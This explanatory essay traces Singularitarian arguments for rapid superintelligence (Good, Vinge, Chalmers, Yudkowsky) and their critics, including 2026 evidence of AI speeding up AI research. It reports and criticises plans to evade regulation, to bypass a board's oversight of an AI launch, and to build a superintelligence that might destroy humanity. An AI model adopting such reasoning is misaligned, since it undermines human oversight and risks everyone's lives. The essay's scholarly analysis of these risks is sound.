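# The Singularitarian case for rapid technological progress and its critics

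## What a technological singularity is and who the Singularitarians were

A technological singularity is the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to predict. Singularitarians, in the sense the word took on in 2000, think such an intelligence is desirable and work to create it. Many concluded that it should come soon because a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, might cure fatal diseases and end poverty. On this view, each year without it means more deaths and delays an enormous good. Critics reply that the same machine might kill everyone, that hurrying makes this more likely, and that little is lost if a good future starts some years late. Other critics doubt that any such machine is coming. The dispute is partly about how quickly AI can improve AI, and partly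 about how to weigh people alive today against people who may live later.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's limit of prediction

The idea of an explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better machine than any human could, its successor could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000.

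Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote Good often omit this condition. Vinge (1993) includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, ends the quotation just before it, although the paper is the most careful defence of Good's argument. Much of the later dispute over speed is about whether anyone can meet that condition in time.

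A related feedback loop depends on speed alone. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work their designers put in, and the designers are themselves human-level machines. Faster hardware then makes the designers work faster, so the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed would pass every finite level within four years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made an argument of this type in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this version in 1996. Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers says, but there is little reason to think human brains are anywhere near the physical limits on speed or intelligence.

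Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". John von Neumann had used it earlier, in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam wrote up in 1958, but von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress getting ever faster. Vinge considered minds greater than human essential to the singularity. His 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, describes four routes to them: an AI, a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

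Vinge was most interested in how little anyone could know about what would follow the singularity. He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will build still greater intelligence on a shorter time scale, and the models people use to think about the future will stop working. As evidence, he pointed to science-fiction writers, who extrapolate technology for a living and had begun to run into what he called "an opaque wall across the future", which kept moving closer. He also warned against picturing a superhuman mind as a fast human mind. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would probably not arrive at a single human insight. He listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results, suggested it might not be the scariest one, and admitted that he would sometimes rather watch the singularity from a thousand years away.

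So the word covers at least three claims, which Yudkowsky sorted out in 2007:

- Accelerating change, the idea of the inventor Ray Kurzweil: technology improves along a smooth exponential curve, and one can read dates off it.
- The intelligence explosion, Good's idea: machines that can improve machines produce ever more capable successors.
- The event horizon, Vinge's idea: past a certain point, prediction fails.

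These meanings do not fit together very well. Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045 by extending trends past the arrival of machines as clever as people, the point after which Vinge thought trends could no longer be used to predict anything. People still switch between the meanings. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that humanity was now in the singularity, he described one long exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is Kurzweil's meaning rather than either of the others.

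The case for hurrying depends on Good's claim. Without an intelligence explosion, or something close to it, AI would be one useful technology among several, and a year's delay would matter less. A strict version of Vinge's claim would defeat the case, because if nobody could know anything about life after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to rush towards it or to hold back. Singularitarians have to assume that some things remain predictable, for instance that a vastly better scientist would cure more diseases.

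### How the word "Singularitarian" changed

Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 to mean someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. He belonged to the Extropians, a circle that hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. In 2000 Yudkowsky, then a young self-taught AI theorist, redefined the word to mean a kind of activist. *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he wrote, required Singularitarians to work for a singularity as well as believe in it. *Singularitarianism*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, describes the early movement as a principled stance aimed at a singularity "for the benefit of humanity as a whole".

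In July 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its express purpose, according to the philosopher David Thorstad in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), was to bring about the singularity sooner. Within a year Yudkowsky had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be kind. The institute began working on how to make AI safe, and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

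Kurzweil broadened the term again in his popular 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, which has a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". He defines a Singularitarian as anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Others have used the word for anyone who predicts that a singularity will happen. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians". Singularitarians in Kurzweil's sense can wait for the singularity, which he predicts for 2045, so only the activists of 2000 need to defend a position on how fast technology should advance.

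### Expected value, existential risk and whose lives count

Nobody has seen a superintelligence or can measure the odds that one would be good, so people who argue about it mostly rely on a rule from decision theory, which is to choose the act with the highest expected value. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

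Suppose a health ministry can afford one of two programmes. A vaccination drive will certainly save 1,000 lives. A research project has a one in 100 chance of saving a million lives, and otherwise saves nobody. The drive's expected value is 1,000 lives, and the project's is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. Maximising expected value therefore means choosing the project, although in 99 cases out of 100 the project will save nobody. Many people are reluctant to accept this. But if someone does accept it, and replaces the million lives with everyone a superintelligence might save, or everyone who would never be born if it went wrong, even quite small probabilities outweigh the rest of the calculation. Advocates of speed and advocates of caution both reach their large conclusions this way.

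The cautious side most fears an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it killed no one. A war that killed billions would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild, and Thorstad points out that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would likely fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

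How bad human extinction would be depends on how we value outcomes. On a person-affecting view, we judge an outcome by its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, we count all the value in an outcome, including the value in the lives of people who will exist only if we make a particular choice. Suppose everyone now alive freely decided to have no children and lived a long, happy life, and humanity then ended. On the person-affecting view, it is hard to identify anyone who is harmed, but on the impersonal view this would be among the worst things that could happen, because thousands of generations of possible good lives would never be lived.

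The views also differ on delay. Someone who dies nine years into a ten-year delay loses everything the superintelligence would have given them, and on the person-affecting view such losses are nearly all that matters. On the impersonal view they also count in full, but both they and the ten-year wait are small compared with a future that could last millions of years, all of which would be lost to extinction. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about AI and still disagree about how fast to build it.

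### Chalmers's argument

Good's paragraph is more of a sketch than a proof. Chalmers filled it in with definitions and premises, so that a doubter can see exactly which one to deny:

1. Before long there will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, then soon after there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, then soon after there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

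It follows that there will be AI++, or superintelligence. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, an effective ban, or unwillingness.

Chalmers argues that people will reach human-level AI because the brain is a machine they will eventually be able to copy. He also argues that since blind evolution has already produced human intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead should manage it faster. The step to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably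 is, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's AI did come from learning methods. In 2010 Chalmers doubted that anyone was close to the right algorithms and said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, so in one respect his argument has held up better than he expected.

The step to AI++ is the explosion itself, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its designers, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total increase never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles. He replied briefly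 that a small difference in design ability, such as the one between Turing and an average person, seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

He also noticed that "intelligence" may be the wrong quantity to focus on. The argument requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the things people care about. Such a link is more plausible for science than for happiness. A brilliant programmer need not be happy, though it might be good at creating happy beings. The explosion could therefore happen as described and still bring few of the benefits its supporters want.

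### Thorstad's objection, and what AI does in research now

Thorstad accepts that machines may come to rival human intelligence but disputes the explosive growth that is supposed to follow. Exponential growth is already a strong assumption, and even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. The usual model of an intelligence explosion assumes faster growth still. It comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the subject well known. He calculates a system's rate of improvement by dividing the design effort going into it by the difficulty of improving it, and he assumes that the difficulty falls as the system gets smarter. With Bostrom's figures, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. In a famous model from 1960, world population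 similarly became infinite in 2026, but growth curves like these tend to flatten.

Thorstad gives five reasons for expecting growth in intelligence to flatten too. First, a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence. Second, good ideas get harder to find. Semiconductor firms kept chips improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so they had to keep adding people and money. Third, bottlenecks limit overall speed. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the last tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Fourth, hardware faces physical limits, since transistors are already about ten atoms wide and circuits overheat. Fifth, performance improves more slowly than hardware. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains.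 Turing is a single data point from the very start of computing, when there were still easy ideas to find.

In 2024 this was a strong reply to the arguments then in print, and it can now be tested against evidence. Between August and October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. Growth in computing power does not explain this, and METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that estimates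 of the increase in pace range from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check everything, because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR rates as most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress, a change that may sound modest next to Bostrom's curve. A model's capability depends on computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. If each had supplied half of past progress, doubling the total while computing power grows as before would mean improving the algorithms three times as fast; Cotra uses a range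 of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter about equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is roughly tenfold, while Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

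That last step already accounts for the effect Thorstad illustrates with his fishing pond, that ideas get harder to find. This is presumably happening at Anthropic, and progress doubled anyway. Thorstad's claim is about what a fixed amount of research effort yields. Good argued that research effort would grow because machines would supply more of it, and this is now happening.

The objection about bottlenecks is also somewhat weaker, at least in the short run, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But experiments still need chips, and chips need factories and power stations, which nobody can build ten times faster just by thinking harder. Thorstad could also fairly say that METR's finding is one point on a curve, as he said of Turing. The finding covers one company over about a year, and it is based on an index of benchmark scores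 on which no score corresponds to being "as far above us as we are above mice". The evidence shows that the loop Good described exists and is currently speeding up, but nobody has shown that it will continue through several orders of magnitude.

Even so, forecasters have changed their views considerably. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. The group's forecasts had barely changed by August. METR then published a report, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take to imply that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario.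 The most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of this below 4%.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress, meaning a system so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than work with the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, while their full model, fitted to METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. These forecasts are not really independent confirmations, because METR's report was the largest single influence on the group. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other people's revised forecasts, including that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence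 by 2030, and has a section on the many who remain sceptical.

Even if Thorstad is right that intelligence will not grow a thousandfold, the Singularitarian case may not depend on such growth. Chalmers remarked that a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. A great many fast machines somewhat better than the best human scientists could produce many of the cures that Singularitarians hope for and much of the damage that critics fear. In 2000, Yudkowsky expected such machines and wanted them sooner. Lifland and colleagues also expect them soon, but want AI companies to pause.

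## The original argument for reaching the singularity as fast as possible

Yudkowsky argued for reaching the singularity quickly in three texts that appeared between 1996 and 2001. He announced the first, an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*, in *Sites*, a post to the Extropians' mailing list (Yudkowsky, 1996). The essay argued that nobody could comprehend minds greater than human, and it offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", to get to the singularity as fast as possible. It opens with the speed-doubling loop. Yudkowsky put estimates of computing speed and the brain's processing power into the loop and got 2021 as the date of the singularity, in the version that Papworth (2005) quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. He added that he would like to reach it sooner.

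Yudkowsky gave fuller reasons later. He worked out the technology, funding and deadlines in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), and explained what the movement stood for in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000, revised April 2001).

Yudkowsky has since withdrawn or disowned these texts, but they survive in web archives and as copies on other people's sites. The Internet Archive has a copy of *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), dated May 27, 2001. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky had already written that he got "large chunks" of the essay wrong. In a note added to *The Plan* after July 2000, he also called much of that text obsolete, because he now thought a small private team might build the AI without the open-source industry he had planned. This did not affect his reasons for hurrying, which he kept in the revised *Principles*.

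### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky never set the argument out step by step. Pieced together, it goes like this:

1. About 150,000 people die every day, and most of the survivors live unhappy lives.
2. A superintelligence could end death and misery.
3. Sooner or later someone will build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people can choose only which comes first.
4. Putting off that choice leaves the options as they are, while people now alive die of old age.
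5. Suppressing a dangerous technology drives the work into secrecy and towards rogue states and terrorists.

Therefore, humanity should create a superintelligence as fast as possible.

The death toll comes from a passage in the *Principles* where Yudkowsky explains why he took up the cause. He wanted to permanently end child abuse, poverty, torture, old age and every other misery. More personally, all four of his grandparents were alive and he wanted to keep them alive. He presented the end of death and misery only as a possibility, and admitted that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up for spare atoms.

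There are two arguments for speed, and a person can accept either without the other. One is based on mercy, since 150,000 people die every day, a superintelligence might save them, and waiting saves nobody. The other, which Yudkowsky called the "survivalist reason", is that a superweapon is coming and only a superintelligence can arrive first and prevent the catastrophe. Someone who thinks death in old age is natural and acceptable could still want superintelligence for this second reason.

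Yudkowsky had a further reason for thinking that humanity cannot avoid the choice. He saw creating greater intelligence as a natural stage in the life of any intelligent species. If humanity lasts another thousand years, he argued, somebody will build an AI or re-engineer a brain, whatever safeguards are in place, and in a million years evolution alone would produce a superintelligence. This may well be right, but it doesn't support hurrying, because something that is bound to happen within a thousand years can usually wait ten. The case for urgency has to rest on the daily deaths or the weapon.

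Most of the argument's steps are factual claims or forecasts. The death toll is a statistic, and events could refute the predictions about superweapons and suppression. The values are mostly unstated. The 150,000 deaths a day create a duty to hurry only if death is bad even for the old and saving the living justifies some risk to everyone. Many people would agree that death is bad, but the risk is harder to justify because nobody had asked the people who would bear it. Yudkowsky was unusually tolerant of risk. He thought that even a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity might be a goal worth sharing.

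Some steps in the argument matter less than they seem to. It would work about as well with 50,000 deaths a day, and the race argument doesn't need superintelligence to bring happiness, as long as it is a better bet than the superweapon. Yudkowsky thought it was, because an intelligence can have a conscience and would at least not be blindly destructive. This is less reassuring given his mention of the spare atoms, because a superintelligence that isn't blindly destructive could still kill people for a reason.

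The claim about suppression matters more, because without it the obvious response to a coming superweapon would be to stop it. Both arguments also depend on the claim that delay doesn't change the options. If waiting made a good outcome much more likely, mercy could be a reason to wait, and even someone in a race might have to weigh the delay against the added safety.

### The race against nanotechnology

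The superweapon Yudkowsky had in mind was nanotechnology in the sense popularized by the engineer Eric Drexler, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. One well-known fear was "grey goo", an accident in which such machines copy themselves without limit. Yudkowsky thought deliberate war was far more likely and far deadlier.

Yudkowsky (1999) argued in *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression* that people can gang up on anyone who starts a fight with ordinary violence, but that in a world with nanotechnology, whoever used force first might wipe out everyone else. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. In *The Plan*, he expected powerful organisations to develop the military uses of nanotechnology as fast as possible, keep them from everyone else, and then turn to blackmail or attack. He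 also admitted that he found it difficult to picture in detail how war would come about.

He ranked nuclear war second among his worries because he thought it would probably leave survivors. It would set civilisation back by ten to fifty years, after which people would face the same race between AI and nanotechnology. He suggested storing knowledge about AI somewhere likely to survive, perhaps in Australia, to give AI a better chance next time.

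Yudkowsky based the target dates on what he called "Current Rate No Singularity", or CRNS. For each technology, he estimated when it would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the other technologies arrived first. Drexler had predicted nanotechnology for 2015. Yudkowsky at first gave it even odds of arriving by 2012, then moved that date to 2010 or earlier after a series of reported breakthroughs. He estimated 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading (copying a human mind into a computer).

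On these figures, AI would arrive about ten years too late, so *The Plan* set 2010 as the deadline for a self-improving AI, with 2005 preferable. Yudkowsky still forecast AI for 2020, but explained in a post titled *Re: Singularity?* that this was how long other researchers would need if he was not running things. Uploading was too far behind to catch up. He had already ruled out starting with better human brains. In *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that improving them would take at least a decade, and that he could not rely on the world lasting that long. AI had the advantage that money could speed it up. He thought that with between $100 million and $1 billion, the Singularity Institute might even beat the deadline.

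Yudkowsky's plan was to start an AI industry. AI would first help programmers write and debug software, companies would pay for that, and their improvements would make better AI possible. METR found similar feedback inside Anthropic in 2026. If nanotechnology still arrived first, Yudkowsky wanted survival stations in space and an AI designed in advance that could run by brute force on the new, much faster hardware.

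Yudkowsky thought the deadline left people little room for care. In *The Plan* he wrote that nobody was in a position to be "picky, at all" about what kind of singularity they got. One of his worst fears was that the institute's own board would lose its nerve when the AI was ready to run, or would meddle in the AI's design and demand unworkable rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He wanted to leave the decision to the engineers. In another post, *Re: Singularity?* (1999), he hoped the whole thing would be over before anyone had time to panic.

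Some of Yudkowsky's readers doubted the deadline. One, whose employer designed advanced computer chips, called the idea of nanotechnological death machines appearing within days "blatantly absurd". He said that building hardware at that scale was hard enough, and that the software was much further behind. Yudkowsky answered that slow nanotechnology scared him more than fast, presumably because slow progress would give more groups time to arm. In early 2001, he reported in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he had expected.

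The predicted war had not happened by 2010 or by 2015. Nobody has built the general-purpose molecular machines that were supposed to cause it, although in *The Plan* Yudkowsky had put a 95% chance on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020. AI, which he had placed a decade behind nanotechnology, moved ahead of it without the emergency programme.

One failed forecast doesn't show that no superweapon is coming, and someone could make the same argument about a danger other than nanotechnology. But the predicted dates were the reason for choosing AI over slower routes, for finishing by 2005 if possible, and for not being picky. If someone had given Yudkowsky the money and his design had worked, he would have rushed to launch a superintelligence to escape a war that was not imminent.

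### The Principle of Nonsuppression

In September 1999, Edwin Evans, another member of the mailing list, raised the idea of trying to slow nanotechnology if it was going to destroy the world. He thought a ban by Japan and a few other countries might postpone the danger, because nanotechnology takes a lot of money and organisation to develop. Replying in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, Yudkowsky (1999) wondered whether Singularitarians should adopt the opposite rule and never be the first to suppress a technology. The rule went into the *Principles* a few months later, with four reasons for it.

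Yudkowsky's practical argument was that bans backfire. If Western democracies stopped working on nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead, just as refusing to develop nuclear weapons could have given victory to Hitler or, later, Stalin. An AI project forced into hiding would also escape public supervision, and nobody outside it could correct its mistakes.

The main critic of the rule on the list was den Otter, who held roughly the opposite of Yudkowsky's views. He wanted to reach superintelligence by gradually enhancing human beings, and he thought AI was the technology to watch and, if necessary, curb. den Otter (1999), in *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression*, called the rule defeatist and pointed out that suppressing the spread of nuclear weapons had worked rather well. Yudkowsky (1999), in a reply under the same title, accepted the example but argued that suppressing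 the creation of a technology does harm, while suppressing its proliferation is a good idea. He even said that if Zyvex, a nanotechnology company he thought well of, developed nanotechnology first, it should immediately conquer the world to keep anyone else from having it.

In a second reply, also titled *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression*, den Otter (1999) answered that the United States could not have conquered the world in 1945 without a catastrophe, and that he wouldn't trust any country with absolute power. He also argued that nanotechnology and AI are much harder to contain than nuclear weapons, so the best way to stop them spreading is to hold them back for as long as possible. This would not require a law, because people could persuade individual scientists to leave dangerous work alone, as many who built the atomic bomb later wished they had done.

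Den Otter had the stronger argument on this point. The distinction between creation and proliferation works for nuclear weapons because bombs need rare materials that inspectors can look for, but software is easy to copy once somebody has created it.

*The Plan* also makes the threat from rogue groups look smaller. Yudkowsky expected in it that building a superintelligence would require rented supercomputers, large sums of money and more genius than any single breakthrough in history. Terrorists would be short of all three. A rogue state might eventually succeed, but it would probably take much longer, which would serve the ban's purpose of delaying superintelligence.

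The Singularitarians would also have caused some of the secrecy themselves. To evade regulation, *The Plan* advises keeping copies of everything offshore, being ready to move the project to Australia or China, and being prepared to go underground, with anonymous programmers sending in encrypted code. Their warning that bans will drive AI research into hiding carries less weight because they were planning to hide their own.

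Yudkowsky also appealed to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by attacking the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had attacked. For everyone who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, he wrote, there is probably someone who loves nanotechnology and fears AI. If each side lobbies against the other's technology, both lose, and less thoughtful organisations take over the field.

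The comparison holds only if both sides prefer a truce to a fight, and den Otter wasn't sure he did. He wrote that sabotaging each other would likely get everyone killed, but so would letting Yudkowsky go ahead with AI. For somebody who believes that, a truce is no better than a fight, so there is no dilemma. The rule suits people who disagree about which technology is more promising, but offers little to someone who thinks the other side's project will kill everyone.

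Yudkowsky also gave an ethical argument that began from uncertainty. He argued that the end does not justify the means because, in human life, the end so often fails to arrive or turns out worthless to the people it was for. He also held that human-level minds cannot trust themselves to steer the future without safeguards. In his view, suppressing technologies to control the future is "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires", and nobody could be sure that building the hardware for AI wouldn't require nanotechnology.

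This is probably the most attractive of Yudkowsky's reasons, but it raises a problem for the rest of his plan. If people cannot trust their own judgement enough to ban a technology, it is hard to see how they can trust it enough to launch a superintelligence on behalf of six billion others. A mistaken ban can end, but he expected the singularity to be permanent.

Yudkowsky's remaining argument was that fear of one technology spreads to others. He compared a campaign against nanotechnology to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. He predicted that a politician who looked into the dangers of nanotechnology would soon come across AI, brain implants and the rest, and that anyone who pushed for a Nanotechnology Safety Act would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". This forecast is plausible, but the argument works only for people who already want AI to go ahead. Someone unsure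 about AI might welcome a law that covered both technologies.

No major government banned nanotechnology, so we can't tell from its slow progress whether a ban would have backfired. Yudkowsky's rule also allowed Singularitarians to act in self-defence against any organisation that deliberately moved against their technology, and to try to convert their competitors.

### Whether delay changes nothing

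In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky asked what delay would achieve, even if it were possible. Humanity would still face the same "fundamental options", he argued, and in the meantime old age would kill many of the people now alive. But delay could change the odds even if the options stayed the same. A patient who postpones an operation for a month still either survives or dies, but the odds improve if the surgeon spends that month learning the procedure. Humanity might likewise still face a superweapon or a superintelligence ten years later, but with a much better idea of how to make the superintelligence safe.

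In *The Plan*, Yudkowsky gave a version of the expected-value rule and concluded that an action matters through the change it makes in the probabilities. He illustrated the rule with two actions. The first has a 30% probability of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% probability of leading to a singularity. The second lowers these to 20% and 45%. He did not work the example through. If a singularity is worth 1, war 0, and a world in which neither has happened yet *v*, the two actions are worth 0.50 + 0.20*v* and 0.45 + 0.35*v*. By his rule, the second action is better whenever *v* is more than a third, even though it makes a singularity less likely. A world that has avoided war and can still try for a singularity might easily be worth that much.

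In 1998 he did have a reason to think that the odds could not be changed. He told den Otter that what happened inside a singularity would depend far more on outside factors than on how it began, and that trying to control it would be disastrous. He was also still sure that superintelligences would be ethical. If he was right, designers would have little to learn, and waiting would be pointless.

By the April 2001 revision, he had given up much of this. He no longer assumed that an ethical superintelligence would be kind in the human sense, and he had begun work on "Friendly AI", which might respect the choices of individual people. If an AI's design can affect how it treats people, time spent on the design can improve the odds of a good outcome. The document still contained the passage on delay, even though he had dropped the main assumption behind it.

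His own record is also evidence that waiting can help. In 1996 he expected to survive the singularity and be upgraded. Two years later he thought it might take him apart for efficiency, and by 2001 he was thinking about how to prevent that. A project that had achieved his 1996 goal immediately could not have drawn on these later doubts.

At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a one-year delay, just under 1% of the six billion alive in 2000. Suppose a superintelligence has a 50% chance of saving everybody and otherwise kills everybody. If we count only the lives of those six billion, the delay is justified once it raises the chance of success to about 50.5%, so a very small gain in safety outweighs even this terrible loss. If the delay also carries a 5% risk that everyone dies in a nanotechnological war, the chance of success has to rise to a little over 53%. These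 figures are only an illustration, but they suggest that the case for speed depended mostly on the danger of nanotechnological war rather than on the daily deaths.

Yudkowsky also replied that the coercion needed for any significant delay would make the outcome worse by pushing the key technologies into secret projects. That is a fair objection to some ways of waiting, but it doesn't apply to a developer who is in the lead and decides to spend another year on testing. When Yudkowsky asked who exactly would gain from buying time, den Otter answered, "Everyone. Mankind." A developer who agreed could wait without anyone's permission, as long as no rival was close behind.

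## Intelligence as the thing to be maximised

Yudkowsky cared about more than preventing deaths in those years. In a February 1999 post about the ends an AI might serve, he gave joy and intelligence as examples, with the philosopher David Pearce's name next to joy and his own next to intelligence. Someone who mainly wants more intelligence can want the singularity soon even if it saves no lives.

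Some who hold this position think intelligence is good in itself, as most people think happiness is, so a universe with more of it is better whether or not anyone is around to enjoy it. Others think intelligence is the best guide to what is good. They argue that people are too ignorant to know what matters, so we should build a mind that can find out. Yudkowsky sometimes wrote as if intelligence were good in itself, but the argument he worked out in detail starts from human ignorance.

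### Building a mind to find the meaning of life

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, told general readers that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". He had worked out the reasoning by about 1997. As Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, later reconstructed it, it went roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning, or what the meaning is.
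2. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero and no choice is better than any other.
3. That possibility therefore drops out of any expected-value calculation, and we can act as if life has a meaning.
4. Philosophers have failed to find the meaning in 2,500 years, so the problem is probably too hard for human beings.
5. A superintelligence could solve it.

Therefore, building a superintelligence is the right thing to do in the meantime.

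He also argued that anyone who thought the machine would wipe out humanity was saying either that wiping out humanity is right, which is no objection, or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine can't be wrong.

The cancellation in steps 2 and 3 does work. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, *V(a)* the value of an act *a* if it does, and *k* the value of every act if it doesn't. The expected value of *a* is *pV(a)* + (1 − *p*)*k*, so the difference between two acts is *p*[*V(a)* − *V(b)*]. The *k* cancels, and the same act has the higher expected value however small *p* is. Yudkowsky later noticed that this works just as well if *k* is 100, so it also removes the possibility that everything is equally meaningful. He took this as a sign that he had been thinking of value as a sort of stuff that outcomes contain.

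The bigger problem is that there are more than two possibilities. Dan Fabulich, another member of the mailing list, noticed this when Yudkowsky used the same reasoning in a design for an AI. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Fabulich (1999) pointed out that a goal may have value for one person and none for anybody else. If the AI broke Fabulich down for spare parts, it might be right to count this as good and he might be right to count it as bad, so he would have no reason to help build it.

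The possibility that value is personal doesn't cancel out of the expected-value calculation. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to there being one true meaning that a superintelligence would serve, and values that outcome at 1. They give a 30% chance to value being personal, in which case the machine destroys what they care about, an outcome they value at −1. In the remaining 60%, nothing matters, so the value is 0. Building the machine then has an expected value of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, while not building it has a value of 0.

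Yudkowsky replied that the AI need only assume that one option is "most correct", and that Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. That may explain how a machine given no goals could choose something, but it doesn't address Fabulich's worry, because the option most correct to the AI might still involve using him for spare parts.

It isn't clear that such a machine would choose anything, either. The FAQ says that an AI starting from a blank slate can reason its way to goals. A LessWrong post called *Real meaning of life has been found* quotes this answer and seeks others who still believe it. One commenter asked why an AI with no goals would carry out the calculation, and why an AI that already had a goal would be motivated to switch by learning about a different one.

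The five steps alone give no reason to hurry, because a machine built later might be more likely to find the answer and act on it. Yudkowsky again based the case for hurrying on the expected war. In December 1999 he wrote that the purpose of AI was to take the next step into the future and end human history "before it gets ugly", by which he mainly meant nanotechnological warfare.

### The Shiva-Singularity

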